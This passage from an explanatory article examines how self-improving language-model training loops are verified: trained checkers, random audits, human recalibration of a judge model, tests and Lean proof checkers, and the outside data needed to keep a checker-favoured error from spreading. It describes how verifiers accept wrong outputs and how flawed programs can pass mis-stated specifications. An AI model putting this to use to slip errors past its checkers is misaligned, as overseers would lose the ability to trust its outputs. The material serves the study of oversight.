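3. A copy without the reference solution learns to match the teacher's predictions, token by token.
4. The second copy also earns a reward when its verdict agrees with the answer key.

After training, the checker works on new problems without a reference solution. In the main test, Qwen3-8B drafted solutions to hard competition problems and revised them for up to 20 rounds using the checker's feedback. On problems the model had solved in fewer than a fifth of its unaided attempts, accuracy reached 27.4% with the trained checker and 20.6% with an untrained one. The gains were larger on science questions. On those the model had never solved, accuracy was 21.0% with the trained checker and 2.1% with the untrained one.

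Training the checker only to give correct verdicts helped very little, so learning to explain errors was important. The untrained checker's scores rose from round to round while accuracy did not change. At the same acceptance rate, solutions the trained checker accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct as those the untrained checker accepted.

Wu and Raghunathan then trained the drafting model to revise its work using the checker's feedback, rewarding it for reaching the right final answer. They started from a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows its accuracy across both groups of hard mathematics problems.

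| Training of the drafting model | First draft | After 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Added practice with its own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Added practice with the trained checker's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Most of the gain in first drafts came from practising revision with rewards based on an answer key, which is an outside signal, rather than from the trained checker. The trained checker mattered more once the model could revise repeatedly. The researchers ran only one round of this training, so it is uncertain whether the checker and the drafting model could keep improving each other.

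### Random audits and a little human guidance

In a random audit, a person or an answer key checks a sample of the outputs that the loop has accepted or delivered. A small audit is enough to measure a large error rate. If a share *u* of the outputs is wrong, an audit of *n* outputs estimates *u* with a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(*u*(1 − *u*)/*n*).

For *u* = 14% and *n* = 100, the margin is about 7 percentage points, so auditing 100 answers would have been enough to show that the 3% estimate in Rajput and colleagues' loop was too low. Rare errors require larger audits. An error that affects 1% of outputs has a 63% chance of appearing at least once among 100 audited outputs and a 95% chance among 300.

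Audits seem less effective as a source of training data. In the simulation, auditing 40% of the inputs and feeding the missed errors back into training lowered delivered error only from 25% to 22%. The classifier's limits probably explain part of this small improvement, since even full training left it wrong on about a quarter of the inputs. Rajput and colleagues suggest auditing the cases where the checker is least certain. This could save effort but would miss confident errors like those Jev and the language models shared.

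People can also correct the checker, so that each correction affects many later verdicts. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, did this while training a model that takes in road video, explains its reasoning and plans a route. A small judge model provided the reward, having learned from a larger model with a written rubric how to score the reasoning. When progress stalled, people reviewed difficult cases and helped revise the rubric.

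The first judge's scores correlated at 0.72 with human scores on the cases from its own round, but at only 0.07 on challenging cases that the researchers collected later. After recalibration, the correlation on the later cases was 0.74. The researchers looked for cases where the judge was uncertain or inconsistent, so 0.07 probably exaggerates how much the judge's agreement with human scores had fallen on the driving model's outputs in general.

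People calibrated the judge on 612 scenarios, while each driving model trained on 25,000 examples. Over three rounds, the reasoning score rose from 60.6 to 71.6, although the third round added only one point. Every round trained a fresh copy of the original model, so the gains came from better judging and better choice of examples. The human effort went beyond the 612 reviews, because people also had to check the quality of about 4,900 annotated scenes for monitoring and testing. A few corrections helped this much partly because other human data showed where to make them, as with the hand-corrected programs of Khan and colleagues.

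### What tests and proof checkers guarantee

Tests and proof checkers follow a fixed procedure, so a persuasive explanation doesn't affect their results. But a test covers only the inputs it includes. If the model that wrote the flawed sorting program from the first section also writes the tests, it may leave out negative numbers there too.

A proof checker can verify a claim for all inputs at once. In Lean, the model writes a precise statement and a proof of it, and a small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic. The kernel won't accept an invalid proof unless it has a bug or someone has added a faulty axiom. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, point out that a proof checker can reject a bad derivation without relying on the model's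 confidence. A model can therefore write almost all of its own training text and still receive an outside signal.

The guarantee applies to the formal statement, which may differ from what a person meant. For the sorting task, the statement could be that for every list of whole numbers, the program returns the sum of the three smallest entries greater than zero. If the statement leaves out "greater than zero", there is a valid proof that the flawed program satisfies it. The statement also has to specify what the program does when a list has only two positive numbers, which the original request left open.

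Other mismatches are harder to notice. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the statement treats the numbers as natural numbers, which can't be negative. If a theorem's assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion has a valid proof.

A model that translates requests into formal statements can therefore introduce its blind spot before the proof begins, and training on the accepted proofs would reinforce it. Someone has to compare each statement with the request, but only once, because the same statement can be used to check any number of attempts. The method can't be used for work such as summaries or advice, where nobody can state formally what makes an answer good.

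The remedies differ both in cost and in how far researchers have tested them in actual training loops.

| Remedy | Strength of the evidence | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model as checker | Far fewer false accepts on fixed outputs, but no successful loop in the same study | More expensive checks and more rejected right answers |
| Several checkers | Useful in simulation, but real panels were worth only two to four independent judges | One check per model, and much less data if all must agree |
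| Checker trained on reference solutions | Clear gains on hard problems, with one round of training for the drafting model | Reference solutions for the training problems |
| Random audits | Reliable for measuring error, weak for correcting it in simulation | Trusted answers for every audited output |
| Human calibration of a judge | Gains over three rounds in one driving system | Expert time, needed again as the model's errors change |
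| Tests | Gains in many loops for code | Errors on untested inputs |
| Proof checkers | Very strong guarantee for the statement as written | Translation into formal language, and review of the statements |

### How much outside information a loop needs

A loop can make good use of very few labelled examples. *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026) describes an AI agent that trained a model to label images of the Earth's surface. The agent had six labelled images and 4,194 unlabelled ones, which it labelled with its best model so far. Over eight generations of training on these labels, the score rose from 56.7 to 61.9, ending 9.0 points above the best model trained on the six images alone. A scorer that the agent couldn't inspect also provided outside information. It rated each candidate model and so determined which one labelled the images for the next generation.

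A small experiment by Zenil and colleagues compares loops with and without outside information. A hidden rule generates a string of zeros and ones. The learner sees the first eight digits, searches for short programs that could have produced them, then adds more evidence over 14 rounds. The researchers repeated this with 48 hidden rules.

| Evidence added in each round | Accuracy on 64 further digits | Hidden rule found |
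|---|---|---|
| The learner's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true digit at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true digit where the candidate programs disagree most | 100% | 100% |

Random outside evidence raised accuracy by 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. All three learners agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so consistency did not show which ones were improving. But the experiment involved no language model, and its "verifier" supplied correct digits instead of judging proposed ones. The closed loop's failure was also nearly inevitable, because adding a program's own prediction to the evidence can never rule that program out.

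The experiment drew on 11,250 possible rules. If every digit halved the number of rules that still fit, the first eight digits would leave about 44, and five or six more would identify the right one. The learner that chose its questions needed 5.0 rounds on average, while the learner that received random digits needed 7.3.

Zenil and colleagues also calculate how much outside data a loop needs if each model copies its training data exactly. The share of outside data in each round can shrink towards zero and still eliminate the difference between the model and the outside data, provided it doesn't shrink too fast. The difference gradually disappears with outside shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but half of it remains with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

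A loop needs a steadier supply if its checker favours an error. Consider the earlier example of a checker that accepts right answers at a rate *a* of 90% and an invisible error at a rate *b* of 95%. Suppose that the visible errors have gone and that a share α of each training set consists of correct outside answers to the same questions. If *R* and *W* are the shares of right and wrong outputs, the odds calculation gives

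*W*′ = (1 − α) × *bW* / (*aR* + *bW*).

The error dies out only if α, the share of the training set that comes from outside, is at least 1 − *a*/*b*, which is about 5% here. If α is 2%, the error eventually settles at about 62% of the model's outputs.

A developer can't calculate this threshold for an error that nobody has noticed, because *b* is unknown. Repeated audits can still show whether there are enough outside answers. If a particular error appears in a growing share of audited outputs each round, the loop needs more outside answers or a checker that catches that error.
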